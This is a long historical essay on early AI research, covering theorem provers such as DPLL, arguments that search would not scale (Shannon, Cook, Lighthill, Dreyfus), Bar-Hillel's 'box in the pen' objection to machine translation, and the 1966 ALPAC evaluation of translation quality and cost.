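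This was easier than it sounds, because Wang found to his surprise that he could rewrite every one of these theorems so that no "some" governed an "all". "Everyone has a parent" has this form, but "someone is everyone's parent" does not. A program has only a limited number of substitutions to try for theorems of this form, so it can always finish. Wang described a procedure for predicate logic in general but had not yet programmed it.

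Even the limited search could take a while. On one theorem the machine printed 15 lines quickly and then paused for more than two minutes, "as if it were thinking hard", while it tried substitutions one after another.

### Gelernter's diagram

Herbert Gelernter of IBM wrote a program for school geometry. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backwards from the goal to subproblems. An algorithm can settle every question in geometry by turning the points into coordinates and solving the resulting algebra, but it was far too slow to use. Gelernter also hoped that geometry would let him exchange ideas with psychologists, who used it in experiments on problem solving.

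His main addition was a diagram, which the program stored as coordinates. Suppose a triangle has corners A at (3, 4), B at (0, 0) and C at (6, 0), and M at (3, 0) is the midpoint of BC. The assumptions say that AB equals AC, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. One way is to find two congruent triangles, one containing each angle. The program might consider two pairs:

- ABM and ACB have sides of 3, 4, 5 and 5, 5, 6. They cannot be congruent, so the program drops this subproblem.
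- ABM and ACM both have sides of 3, 4 and 5, so the program tries to prove them congruent.

The diagram narrowed the search but was not part of the proof. The program could safely reject any statement that was false in an accurate diagram, because such a statement cannot follow from the assumptions. A statement that was true in the diagram still needed a proof, since it might be true there only by coincidence.

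Gelernter's program also used symmetry to shorten proofs. If the two halves of a figure have the same properties, an argument about one half also applies to the other.

People often solve a geometry problem by adding a line or a point. After discussions with Gelernter, the logician Abraham Robinson observed in 1957 that these additions resemble the objects that a predicate-logic program must find and substitute into its formulas before it can finish a proof.

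### Gilmore's program and the trouble with multiplying out

Paul Gilmore's program, also for the IBM 704, looked for such objects without any guidance. It relied on a theorem Jacques Herbrand published in 1930. To prove a statement, one can assume it is false and substitute particular objects for the variables until the results contradict each other. To prove that Socrates is mortal, one assumes that all humans are mortal, Socrates is human and Socrates is not mortal. Substituting Socrates into the statement about all humans gives "if Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal". Propositional logic is enough to show that this contradicts the other two assumptions.

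The number of objects can be infinite. If everyone has a parent, the program had to consider Socrates, his parent, that parent's parent and so on. It generated substitutions in a fixed order and tested for a contradiction as it went.

Gilmore's test multiplied out the formulas. "(p or q) and (r or s)" becomes four combinations: p and r, p and s, q and r, or q and s. The formulas contradict each other if every combination contains both a letter and its negation. Thirty brackets with two items each would give more than a billion combinations.

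The program made only seven substitutions in 21 minutes on one of Gilmore's test formulas and found no proof. Each substitution produced brackets of one, three and four items, giving 12 combinations, so seven substitutions gave up to 12<sup>7</sup>, about 36 million. A proof required 25 substitutions in the order that Davis and the philosopher Hilary Putnam later used, giving up to 10<sup>27</sup> combinations. Dag Prawitz and two colleagues described a similar program with the same limitations in a 1960 paper.

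### The Davis–Putnam procedure

Davis and Putnam, in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, solved the same formula by hand in under half an hour. They kept Herbrand's method of substitution but replaced the test. Their paper appeared in 1960, though they had worked out its rules in the summer of 1958 with money from the US National Security Agency.

Their procedure never multiplies out the whole formula. It writes the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. A clause consists of letters or negated letters joined by "or". Here is an example with five:

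1. p or q
2. p or not-q
3. not-p or r
4. not-p or not-r
5. r or s

The procedure first looks for a clause with a single item, such as "p". That item must be true, which satisfies every clause containing it, so the procedure deletes those clauses. It also removes the item's negation from any other clause, because the negation must be false. If both "p" and "not-p" stand alone as clauses, the formula is contradictory.

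None of the five clauses has just one item, so the procedure next checks for letters that appear only with "not" or only without it. The letter s appears only in clause 5, without "not". Making s true satisfies that clause and cannot make any other clause false, so the procedure deletes clause 5.

Davis and Putnam's last rule eliminates a letter by combining each clause that contains it with each clause that contains its negation. For p, this replaces the remaining four clauses with four new ones:

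- q or r
- q or not-r
- not-q or r
- not-q or not-r

Eliminating q in the same way leaves "r" and "not-r", which contradict each other, so the original formula is contradictory. If that formula came from assuming that a theorem was false, the contradiction proves the theorem.

The rule takes at most one round per letter, but the formula can grow in each round. If 10 clauses contain p and 10 contain not-p, the rule can produce 100 new clauses, most of them longer than the old ones.

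### How DPLL changed it

When George Logemann and Donald Loveland programmed the Davis–Putnam procedure on New York University's IBM 704, the clauses multiplied and filled the memory. With Davis, they replaced the procedure's last rule with one that tries both truth values of a letter. Davis and Putnam had already listed this rule in 1958 as case analysis. The revised procedure is called DPLL, for Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland.

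| Clause | What remains if p is true | What remains if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| p or q | Nothing; the clause is satisfied | q |
| p or not-q | Nothing; the clause is satisfied | not-q |
| not-p or r | r | Nothing; the clause is satisfied |
| not-p or not-r | not-r | Nothing; the clause is satisfied |

If p is true, r would have to be both true and false. The program then goes back and tries making p false, but then q would have to be both true and false. Both values of p fail, so the clauses are contradictory. Without clause 4, the program could satisfy all the rest by making p and r true. It would then have no proof yet and would have to make more substitutions.

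Splitting produces shorter clauses, often with a single item, so the program can then apply the simpler rules. It also saved memory, because the program worked on one case and kept the other on magnetic tape, where it could reach the most recently stored case first. Davis, Logemann and Loveland published the revision in 1962 in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving*. They reported that in under two minutes it proved the formula that Gilmore's program had failed to prove. It made about 60 substitutions, more than Davis and Putnam had needed by hand, because it generated them in a different order.

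Davis and colleagues had hoped to prove some nontrivial mathematics and called the results "somewhat disappointing". The program could handle one or two thousand substitutions instead of 10 or 20, enough for a formula that says, in effect, that every uniformly continuous function is continuous. That formula took just over two minutes. But the number of substitutions needed depended heavily on the order of the data, and shuffling the punched cards could change it from 500 to 5,000.

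The program could not prove an elementary theorem about groups. A group is a set with an operation, such as addition, that can be undone, and the theorem is that whatever undoes an element from the left also undoes it from the right. The proof needs only seven clauses. To find them, the program had to choose objects for six variables. It numbered the objects and tried combinations in order of the sum of their numbers. One of the seven uses objects 2, 3, 1, 5, 1 and 3, whose numbers add up to 15. The program had to try the 3,003 combinations with smaller sums first, and it ran out of memory after about 1,300.

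Davis and Putnam had thought that testing large propositional formulas was the main obstacle, a conclusion Davis later called "rather naive". DPLL tested the formulas very efficiently, but most of the substitutions it received were irrelevant. In 1960 Prawitz published the better idea of choosing substitutions only when they would make one item contradict another. His own procedure still multiplied out its formulas, but the idea contributed to resolution, which Alan Robinson published in 1965.

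### Old theorems and new ones

Nearly all the theorems these programs proved were already known. Their makers chose them deliberately, because failure to prove a known theorem reveals a fault in the method, while a program may fail to prove a conjecture simply because the conjecture is false.

The Logic Theorist found a proof of *2.85 that was shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*, and Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him. Shrager attributes this proof to the runs on the first 52 theorems, but it must have come from another trial, because *2.85 is the second-to-last theorem in a chapter of more than 60.

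Whitehead and Russell had used predicate logic to prove theorem *13.3, but Wang's program proved it with propositional logic alone. Wang at first suspected an error in his program, then checked the theorem and found that propositional logic was enough.

Wang also tried to make a computer choose theorems for itself. The program combined short formulas, tested the results and discarded some kinds of trivial theorem. In an hour it tested about 14,000 candidates and stored about 1,000 theorems. One was that if P and P and Q are true, then "P implies P" and Q are true. Some of the formulas had probably never been written down before, but there were so many that Wang did not attempt to analyse them, and he did not show that a machine could find an important theorem.

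## Theoretical arguments that the methods would not scale

The early programs worked on small problems, and several people made theoretical arguments that the programs' methods would fail on larger ones. Most of these arguments were partly right, but readers have often drawn stronger conclusions from them than the premises support. Shannon's count of possible chess games is the best-known example.

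### How Shannon counted the games of chess

Shannon based his figure of 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play on about 30 legal moves per position, an average that de Groot had found in master games, and a typical length of 40 moves on each side. He rounded the 900 (30 × 30) possibilities for one move by each side up to 1,000; without the rounding, the figure is about 10<sup>118</sup>. He considered his estimate conservative because players usually resign well before checkmate, while a machine would have to calculate to the end.

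Shannon wrote that a chess machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 3 × 10<sup>106</sup> years. Many lines lead to the same position, and he estimated that there were only about 10<sup>43</sup> possible positions, but a machine that examined each position once, at a million a second, would still take about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> years.

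The argument against exhaustive play has two premises:

1. To play perfectly by search alone, a program must examine enough lines to prove which moves are best. Even with alpha–beta pruning and the best possible move order, that is about 10<sup>60</sup> lines.
2. No computer can examine so many.

No program will therefore play perfect chess in this way, but one could still play well, since it only has to find better moves than an opponent who cannot examine the whole tree either. Shannon made this distinction himself, calling perfect chess impractical and legal chess trivial, and aimed for a skilful game somewhere in between.

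The growth of the tree limits how much deeper a faster computer can search, but alpha–beta pruning eases the limit. With the best move order, each ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, the square root of 30, instead of 30. A computer a million times as fast can then search about eight plies deeper instead of four. This gain was enough to make searching nearly every move worthwhile. Most chess programs today are closer to Shannon's type A than to type B, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, though they still search some lines more selectively than others.

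Some exact results are possible without searching the whole tree. Shannon proved that White could at least draw if the rules of chess let players pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black then faces the mirror image of a position that has no winning move. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play correctly. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, but the group's programs had to examine only about 10<sup>14</sup> of them.

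### Hard formulas and the Lighthill report

Proof search grows in a similar way, because each new variable in a propositional formula doubles the number of combinations of true and false. DPLL often avoids trying most of them. In 1971 Stephen Cook, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a reason to doubt that any procedure could do so for every formula.

Cook considered problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. "Quick" means that the number of steps needed to check a solution grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. He showed how to turn any such problem into a propositional formula that can be made true, by assigning true or false to each of its variables, exactly when the problem has a solution.

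Suppose someone wants to colour countries A, B and C red or blue so that no neighbours match. Let a mean that A is red, and likewise for b and c. If A and B share a border, the formula includes the clauses "(a or b) and (not-a or not-b)". If all three countries border one another, the formula has two such clauses for each pair, making six. No assignment satisfies all six, because two of the three countries must have the same colour.

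A quick test for every propositional formula would therefore also solve timetabling, route planning and many other problems quickly. Problems with this property whose solutions are quick to check are called NP-complete. One of them is finding a formal proof no longer than a given length. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel had already asked how long such a search must take. He thought that if the time grew only in proportion to the length of the proof, or to its square, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

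Cook's theorem implies that every procedure will be slow on some formulas if we assume, as most computer scientists do, that some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve. To predict that theorem provers will fail in practice, we must also assume that the formulas people care about are among the slow ones, and this has often been false. For example, SAT solvers descended from DPLL settle formulas from chip design with hundreds of thousands of variables.

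DPLL is provably slow on some formulas. One example encodes the task of putting 11 pigeons into 10 holes so that no two share a hole, using 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Counting shows that the task is impossible, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of steps resolution needs to show this grows exponentially with the number of holes. The same is true of DPLL, because each failed DPLL search amounts to a resolution proof. A program that can reason by counting avoids the problem.

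In a review of AI written for the Science Research Council and published in 1973, the British mathematician James Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on a "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster, so a method that succeeds on a small, simplified problem may be useless on a realistic one. He thought programs did better when people built in detailed knowledge of a particular problem.

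Researchers had known about this problem from the start. Shannon had calculated the size of the chess tree 23 years earlier, and heuristics existed to reduce such searches. But Lighthill also argued that the heuristics did not reduce them enough, and there was good evidence for this. Davis, Logemann and Loveland's program, for instance, had run out of memory on an elementary theorem about groups. The historian Daniel Crevier, quoted by Muehlhauser, likewise concluded that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s were useful only for carefully simplified problems in restricted areas.

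According to another history that Muehlhauser cites, the British government relied on Lighthill's report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill was largely right about the general-purpose programs of his day. But the combinatorial explosion did not stop progress in chess or propositional logic, where better pruning and faster computers made much larger searches possible.

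### What no procedure can decide

Church and Turing's result that predicate logic is undecidable, so that no procedure settles every question in it, dates from 1936. In modern terms, Turing's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program D could tell whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input.
2. Someone could then write a program E that reads the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is yes, E runs forever. If it is no, E stops.
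3. Given its own text, E would stop only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so D cannot exist.
4. For any program and input, one can write a predicate-logic formula that is provable exactly when the program stops on that input.
5. A procedure that decided every formula would therefore do D's job, so no such procedure exists.

In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Wang replied that nobody tries to settle every question in a field, and that a particular question in an undecidable field is often easier than one in a decidable field. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved a result in 1974 that supports the second point. Statements about adding whole numbers, which Davis's 1954 program dealt with, are decidable, but for some of them every decision procedure takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement, roughly as 2 to the power of an exponential.

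Wang gave a similar answer to the objection based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that the usual axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, leave some true statements unprovable. He observed that no "garden-variety" theorem of number theory had been shown to be one of these statements. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a fairly natural statement about finite sets that those axioms cannot prove, although stronger ones can. Such examples are unusual, so Wang's reply still holds for most theorems.

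Wang's best evidence was that every predicate-logic theorem in *Principia* had a form his program could decide. But these theorems are introductory, and research mathematics is harder. The early provers rarely failed because of undecidability. Gilmore's program, for example, ran out of time on a formula that had a proof.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organized the 1952 conference at MIT that Dostert attended. He made the most influential theoretical argument against machine translation in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where children play, and many languages have different words for the two. The argument has five steps:

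1. A high-quality translation must give "pen" the meaning that a competent reader would.
2. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
3. The passage does not mention these sizes, so a program would have to get them from somewhere else.
4. Other sentences depend on other facts, so a program would need "a universal encyclopedia" and the ability to draw conclusions from it.
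5. Nobody could provide these in the foreseeable future, so fully automatic high-quality translation was out of reach.

Bar-Hillel was directly answering Weaver, who expected that enough surrounding words would settle a word's meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that they would for intelligent readers, who already know about the world. A program that relied only on which words occurred together would correctly pick the writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen", where it is wrong.

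A list of facts would not be enough either, because the facts people know are endless. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People work these facts out when they need them. Macklovitch (1995) likewise points out that a program must reason about sizes, as well as know them, to translate "pen".

Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occurred, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occurred at all, a machine translation presented as equal to a human's would need a post-editor to check it. He wanted researchers to work on this partnership between people and machines instead of waiting for full automation.

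He also warned against judging progress by the number of ambiguities a program had removed. A program might reduce the possible versions of a 20-word sentence from tens of thousands to 81, leaving only four words with three possible translations each. He expected the remaining choices to take many times the effort already spent.

Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, added an argument about readers' time. Suppose a translator spends two hours on a page that 100 scientists will each read in six minutes. If a rough machine translation takes each scientist 12 minutes to read, it saves the translator two hours but adds ten hours of reading in total. A faster computer would barely change this unless the translation also improved.

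### Whether people had to write the knowledge in

When Bar-Hillel presented his argument, colleagues usually asked why someone could not give the machine the knowledge it lacked, a suggestion he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". His argument combines the claim that translation requires knowledge of the world with the claim that nobody can get enough of that knowledge into a computer. The second claim is much weaker if a program can learn from text instead of relying on people to enter every fact.

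Bar-Hillel had considered learning from the beginning. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1951) wrote that resolving ambiguous words would require either the frequencies of word sequences, which no linguist had, or a "learning" organ, which was still rudimentary. Bar-Hillel (1953) thought full automation would take trillions of bits of storage, programs that learned, or a combination of the two. One trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which now fits on an ordinary laptop.

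In the lecture "Why machines won't learn to translate well", Bar-Hillel (1962) declared translation by fixed rules dead and translation by learning "still-born". He pointed out that Samuel's checkers program was given the rules and a good set of strategies, and learned only how to rank the strategies. A computer learning to translate would have to discover grammar, and he called "induction" a "magic word" that concealed how little anyone knew about doing this. Children can do it, he argued, because evolution has given their brains a special structure for language.

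His description of Samuel's program was roughly fair, but the limits of learning programs in 1962 were poor evidence about the limits of later programs. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) agrees with him that supplying all the necessary knowledge is impractical, and proposes learning from large amounts of ordinary text. Neural translation systems learn this way. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that adding knowledge from earlier training on text improved such systems on sentences that require common sense.

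### Testing translation systems on such sentences

Because a system can translate a single sentence correctly by luck, Ernest Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, proposed testing systems on pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too large" or because "it's too small". "It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The French nouns for the two objects differ in gender, so the pronoun in the translation shows which one the system chose.

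*The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2020, tested neural translation systems on pairs of ambiguous Chinese sentences. One Chinese word, for example, means "attack" in a sentence about troops and an enemy building, but "research" in a sentence about a technical problem. Each of the 1,200 test items had a right and a wrong English translation, so guessing would score 50%. The translation systems scored at most 60.1%. BERT, a language model trained on text, scored 71.2% on 1,124 of the items by judging the English translations without seeing the Chinese, which suggests that text contains some of the necessary knowledge.

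Newer results on this test are harder to interpret. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used it to compare DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, and found no significant difference. But it used automatic quality scores, which do not show how many ambiguities either model resolved. In one case, a translation that was probably better received a lower score than a worse one.

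In 2024 the translator Michael Farrell tested machine translation of Bar-Hillel's original passage into Italian. GPT-4 translated "pen" as *penna*, a writing pen, while Google Translate and DeepL chose *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen (Farrell 2024, *You, human*). Farrell did not accept that the two successful systems understood sizes. The passage is also famous, so discussions of it may have been in a system's training data.

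Less familiar sentences are a better test. In *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023), Ernest Davis tested a French sentence in which Henry sits between Marie and the stage, blocking "sa" view. The word can mean "his" or "her", but here it must mean "her" because Marie's view is the one blocked. All five systems he was able to test wrote "his view". Davis had been collecting sentences that caused errors since 2016, so the systems' failure rate on his list is a poor guide to how often they fail on ordinary text. He also found that the systems had improved steadily.

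*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) is likewise a collection of difficult examples, with 3,456 in 109 languages. In one, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, so both must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for female nurses. The collection does not show how often such mistakes happen, and Zouhar and colleagues say that standard translation tests are nearly too easy for the best systems.

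Bar-Hillel was therefore right that translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world, and these systems still made errors that a careful post-editor would catch. But he expected too little from learning, since systems now resolve many ambiguities that depend on such knowledge without a hand-written universal encyclopedia.

### Dreyfus, Papert and a game of chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more general case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in 1965. He saw the same pattern in translation, game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition, where quick success with easy tasks or low-quality results was followed by much slower progress. Researchers treated the first successes as steps towards human intelligence, which Dreyfus compared to the first man to climb a tree claiming progress towards reaching the moon.

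Dreyfus added a premise about people, because a slowdown alone does not prove that a method has reached its limit. He argued that a chess master notices a promising area of the board without checking the alternatives one by one. People also tell what is essential from what is not, and use context to tolerate ambiguity. He did not think heuristic search could reproduce these abilities. If he was right, success on small problems was no reason to expect success on large ones.

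He wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. He did not say, as many people remember, that a computer could never beat a ten-year-old, or beat him. He argued that the growth of the search tree was a serious obstacle for programs that lacked a master's sense of where to look. He considered chess a formal game too large to search completely, but thought translation could not be reduced to formal rules at all.

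In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. The newsletter of a professional group for AI researchers reported the result under a headline that contrasted his loss with his supposed view that a ten-year-old could beat the machine.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. He accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs and of presenting ordinary engineering difficulties as limits of digital computers. He especially mocked the claim that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong.

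The game showed that by 1967 a program could beat at least one amateur, so Dreyfus's description of the state of computer chess was out of date. It did not show that the description had been false in 1965. It also did not test his claim about how people think, because a program can win by a different method. Later chess programs won by searching far more positions than any master does. Dreyfus was right that these programs and people played differently, but he overestimated how much of an obstacle this would be in chess.

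Dreyfus's argument about extrapolation was stronger. Simon's ten-year deadline passed in November 1967 with a human still champion. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses, though not confidently, that he himself would have found it persuasive at the time.

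## The 1966 tests of machine translation

The last date in Dostert's forecast passed in January 1959. By 1964, the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had supported machine translation research for about a decade and had paid for most of it. They asked for outside advice on whether it was worth continuing, and in April the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC).

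John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who had doubted the optimists in 1961, chaired the committee. Its members included the psychologist John Carroll and two former machine translation researchers, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), both researchers had become disillusioned with the field's progress. The committee published its findings in the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* in November 1966.

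The agencies wanted advice on what research and development to support. The committee reasoned that they could justify funding research that was either intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or that might soon save money, improve performance or meet an operational need. Since the sponsors' aims had mostly been practical, the committee studied translation as a whole, including its costs and the supply of translators.

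The committee defined machine translation as using an algorithm to produce "useful target text, without recourse to human translation or editing". By this definition, nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. The Air Force system that used Gilbert King's photoscopic disk was translating about 100,000 Russian words each working day in 1964, but it didn't count because people corrected its output. Georgetown had also resorted to this correction, called post-editing, when it tried to produce useful translations in 1962. The definition was strict, but Dostert had given the committee reason to use it by playing down the need for editing.

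### How Carroll compared six translations

The government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so Carroll (1966) designed one in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*. He used translations of a Soviet book on cybernetics, *Mashina i Mysl'* ("Machine and Thought"). Of the three human translations, one was published and supposedly careful, and two translators had dictated the others quickly. Three programs, which he identified only as A, B and C, had produced the machine translations.

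Carroll picked 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. Each sentence had six translations, which made 864 versions to rate. He divided them into six sets, each containing every sentence once, and rotated the translations so that a rater might see a human translation of the first sentence and program A's translation of the second. No rater saw two versions of the same sentence, because a good translation would have helped them understand a bad one. Raters saw the sentences one at a time and in random order, so context could not help them either.

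Eighteen of the raters were Harvard science students who knew no Russian and had scored high on a test of verbal ability. The other 18 could read Russian, and several of them translated scientific Russian professionally. Three raters from each group rated each set. The raters knew that machines had produced some of the sentences but not which ones.

To make a scale of intelligibility, Carroll sorted about 200 translated sentences into nine piles that seemed to him evenly spaced, then wrote a description of each pile. These are five of the nine points, in shortened form:

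| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 9 | Reads like ordinary text |
| 7 | Generally clear, but with weaker style, wording or word order |
| 5 | The general idea is clear only after considerable study, but the reader is then fairly confident of it |
| 3 | Reads like nonsense, though with much study the reader can guess at the idea |
| 1 | No amount of study would reveal the meaning |

A readable sentence can still be a wrong translation, so Carroll also measured fidelity, though indirectly. After rating a translated sentence for intelligibility, the rater looked at the original and scored how much it added to or changed what the translation had conveyed, so a high score meant an unfaithful translation. This scale also had nine points, plus a zero for cases where the translator had supplied information missing from the original. The Russian readers used the Russian text, while the students used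 a new English translation that two Harvard specialists in Slavic languages had carefully prepared.

One sentence shows why he needed both scales. The specialists' version was "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton". The published translation was "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", which denies that any machine comes close. The students rated the published version 8.33 for intelligibility, but rated the specialists' version 5.67 for how much it added to the published one.

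### Carroll's results

The students' average scores for intelligibility were as follows:

| Translation | Mean score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, dictated | 8.21 |
| Human, dictated by another translator | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C | 4.73 |

The best program scored 1.64 points below the worst human translator. Every difference between a human and a machine translation was statistically significant, but the differences between the two best human translations and between programs A and B were not. Scores close to 5 mean that a reader could usually get the general idea of a machine-translated sentence, but only by studying it. Timed with stopwatches, the raters also took about twice as long to read and rate the machine sentences as the human ones.

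The translations ranked in almost the same order on fidelity. The readers who knew Russian rated the translations as slightly more intelligible, probably because Carroll had told them to use their Russian to work out what a sentence meant.

Some machine sentences nevertheless scored higher than some human ones. The programs' sentences varied much more in quality, since a program could do well on one construction or word and badly on another, and the human translators sometimes made mistakes. For the sentence about automatons, one dictated human translation read "However, far from each machine is called an automatic machine", which follows the Russian too literally. Program A produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine". The Russian readers gave the human version 4.00 and the machine version 8.00. But the students slightly preferred the human version, by 7.33 to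 7.00, and each group had only three raters, so this one sentence is weak evidence. On another sentence, program C left the reader to choose among alternatives, producing "Any/which/some/what degree/power of the automation" where a person had written "What degree of automation".

The experiment covered only one book, and Carroll left out sentences with formulas and any that a translation had omitted. His students were unusually able readers, and other people might have found the machine sentences even harder. But he compared translations of the same sentences under the same conditions, and the gap between the human and machine translations was large. He predicted that his scale would distinguish human from machine translations "for a long time to come".

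### Reading, correcting and paying for machine output

The committee also used a study by David Orr and Victor Small, later published as *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents* (1967). They gave technically trained readers comprehension tests on Russian articles in three forms: unedited output from the Air Force system, post-edited output and ordinary human translation. The table shows how much worse readers did with machine output than with human translations.

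| Measure | Physics, unedited | Physics, post-edited | Earth sciences, unedited | Earth sciences, post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% lower | 3% lower | 16% lower | 5% lower |
| Reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Comprehension | 29% lower | 13% lower | 25% lower | 23% lower |

Post-editing more than halved the loss of comprehension in physics but made little difference in the earth sciences.

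Post-editing also removed most of the machine's price advantage. Post-edited machine translation cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, excluding overhead and equipment, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for its contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that employed specialists to translate part-time at home, charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. The committee said this was less than half the Air Force's price for machine translation, but it was comparing English words with Russian ones. A Russian text becomes about 1.35 times as long in English, so the agency's price was equivalent to $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, or 60% of the price of post-edited machine translation.

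Post-editing made up 31% of the Air Force's cost, and assembling the final pages, with their figures and equations, made up 40%. Even if the program's output had needed no post-editing, the cost would have been about $25, still above the agency's price. An average document took 109 days, largely because of waits for post-editing and production, while the agency promised 50 pages in 15 days.

Unedited output cost $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, $13.97 less than the agency's translations. But readers' time also costs money, as Bar-Hillel had argued in 1962. The committee assumed that a reader took twice as long to read unedited output, which added 0.08 hours per 1,000 words. At $10 an hour, each reader added 80 cents to the cost, so unedited output was cheaper for up to 17 readers and more expensive for 18 or more.

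That limit depends heavily on the assumed reading time, which came from Carroll's stopwatch figures and included the time people spent deciding on a rating. If the committee had used Orr and Small's figure of 21% instead, the limit would have been between 65 and 83 readers, depending on whether the 21% refers to speed or time. Neither calculation includes the cost of misunderstanding the text. The committee pointed out that one agency made 175 copies of most translations, but did not establish how many people read them.

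In another experiment, 23 translators translated one excerpt from *Mashina i Mysl'* and post-edited a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on each task. The four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. Part of this change may be due to chance, because people who do unusually well or badly on one text tend to be closer to average on the next. Eight of the 23 found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the others found it about the same. Only one said he seldom needed to look at the Russian text.

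The committee had weaker evidence for its claim that the agency's translations were better than the Air Force's. Seven editors ranked five translations from each, and the agency's did better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Air Force's five also included a rough draft by a human translator, which ranked last. Without that draft, the Air Force's average rises from 300 points to 355, compared with 470 for the agency.

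### Whether anyone needed more translation

The committee wrote that "there is no emergency in the field of translation." The Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee cited studies suggesting that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

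This was good evidence against a shortage of translators, but it did not show whether cheaper translation would be useful. One government programme that supplied free translations received five times as many requests as it could meet. The committee dismissed this, arguing that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. But the demand also suggests that if machine translation were cheap enough, people would use it to read texts that nobody was paying to translate. Hutchins also criticizes the committee for considering only American scientists and government agencies and overlooking the needs of commerce and industry.

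### The comparison with 1954

The committee printed samples from four recent systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology, and the samples were hard to read. One system called guinea pigs "maritime piglets", and another turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics". The committee then listed sentences from the 1954 demonstration and pointed out that the older translations were more readable.

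Hutchins (2004) calls such comparisons "invalid". The 1954 program was only a "showcase" for sentences Garvin had chosen. The later systems had to translate an article that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still experimental. The comparison therefore cannot show that machine translation had got worse, or even that it had failed to improve. It does support the committee's narrower point that early results on simple or selected text had been "deceptively encouraging".

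Carroll's results do not depend on this comparison, because he did not use the 1954 sentences and his human and machine translations all came from the same book. His experiment is good evidence that unedited machine translation was much worse than human translation in the mid-1960s, but it could not show how soon a better method would appear. Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, told Pierce that he was convinced fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that the basic knowledge was missing and nobody could say how soon it would come. The committee thought rapid success very unlikely.

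### What the committee recommended and what happened

The committee wanted the government to support computational linguistics (the study of language using computers) as a science, without expecting practical translations from it. It also recommended work on making translation faster, cheaper and easier to evaluate, including computer aids for human translators.

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee was impressed by a computer aid for translators at a West German military translation agency in Mannheim. Translators there underlined the technical terms they needed in a text, and a computer printed a glossary of those terms. In a small trial, translators using conventional dictionaries took 66% longer on average than those with the glossary.

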